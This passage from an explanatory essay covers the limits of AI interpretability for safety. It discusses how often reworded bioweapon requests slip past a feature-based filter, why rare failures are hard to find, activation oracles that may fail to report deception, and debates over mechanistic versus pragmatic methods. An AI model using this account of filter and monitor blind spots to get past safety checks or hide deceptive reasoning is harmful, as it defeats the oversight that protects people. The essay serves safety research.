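A developer may want to be sure that a model will never help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose the developer blocks dangerous requests with a feature that misses 7% of rewordings, close to the lowest rate that Karne found. The feature would be good enough for estimating how common such requests are. But if misses are independent, someone who tries ten rewordings has a 52% chance of getting at least one past the filter. With a miss rate of 15%, the chance is 80%.

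Testing a model's outputs is a poor substitute for looking inside it when failures are rare. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a tester needs about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. People look inside networks partly in the hope of finding these failures sooner, but internal methods can miss them too. Ladner and Althoff note that a replacement model can match the network closely and still have too few features to represent something unsafe.

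*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can develop blind spots for particular concepts. If an auditor asks whether a model is considering deception and the oracle answers no, the auditor can't tell whether the concept is absent or the oracle fails to report it. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly caution that when a labelled feature is inactive, the information may still be present. An active "deception" feature is therefore a reason to investigate, but an inactive one is only weak evidence that the model isn't considering deception.

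### The dispute over aims

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these limits. Some judge explanations by their usefulness. Neel Nanda, who led the earlier study of addition on a clock, was among the DeepMind researchers who tested autoencoders on harmful requests and gave the autoencoders lower priority after simple probes did better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this pragmatic approach. It treats an explanation as a simpler model for answering chosen questions, and asks researchers to specify the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and how to measure error.

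The best argument for judging explanations by their usefulness is that usefulness is hard to fake. Researchers can produce a plausible account even of a random network, but a method that beats a simple alternative on a task with known answers has passed a test it could have failed. However, known answers are seldom available for rare behaviour. A useful method may also provide little understanding, as when a probe detects harmful intent without showing what it responded to.

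Others would study larger patterns of activity. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI researchers with meteorologists, who forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. They argue for working at the level where the most stable regularities appear. Their best evidence is that models behave largely the same when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the overall organization matters more than any single part. The success of steering with simple directions also supports their view, as does the use of activity patterns to remove dangerous knowledge from models. But a direction calculated from typical examples may give wrong results for unusual ones.

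The strongest reason to keep looking for a full mechanism is to understand those exceptions. Two networks can give the same answers on every test input but different answers on other inputs, so a conclusion about untested inputs needs some account of how the network computes its answers. Even a partial mechanism can help. For example, researchers used a sparse model's list circuit to predict an error that ordinary models also made.

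Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that researchers might achieve an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a brain scan shows which regions are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison better fits their own approach.

Ladner and Althoff propose extending guarantees from single layers to a whole model by checking each block of layers separately, then showing that every output one block can produce lies within the range of inputs checked for the next. The ranges they can check are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. If the method worked, it would guarantee that the replacement model stays close to the original for rewordings of a given sentence. Someone would still have to choose the sentences and check that the features' labels were right.
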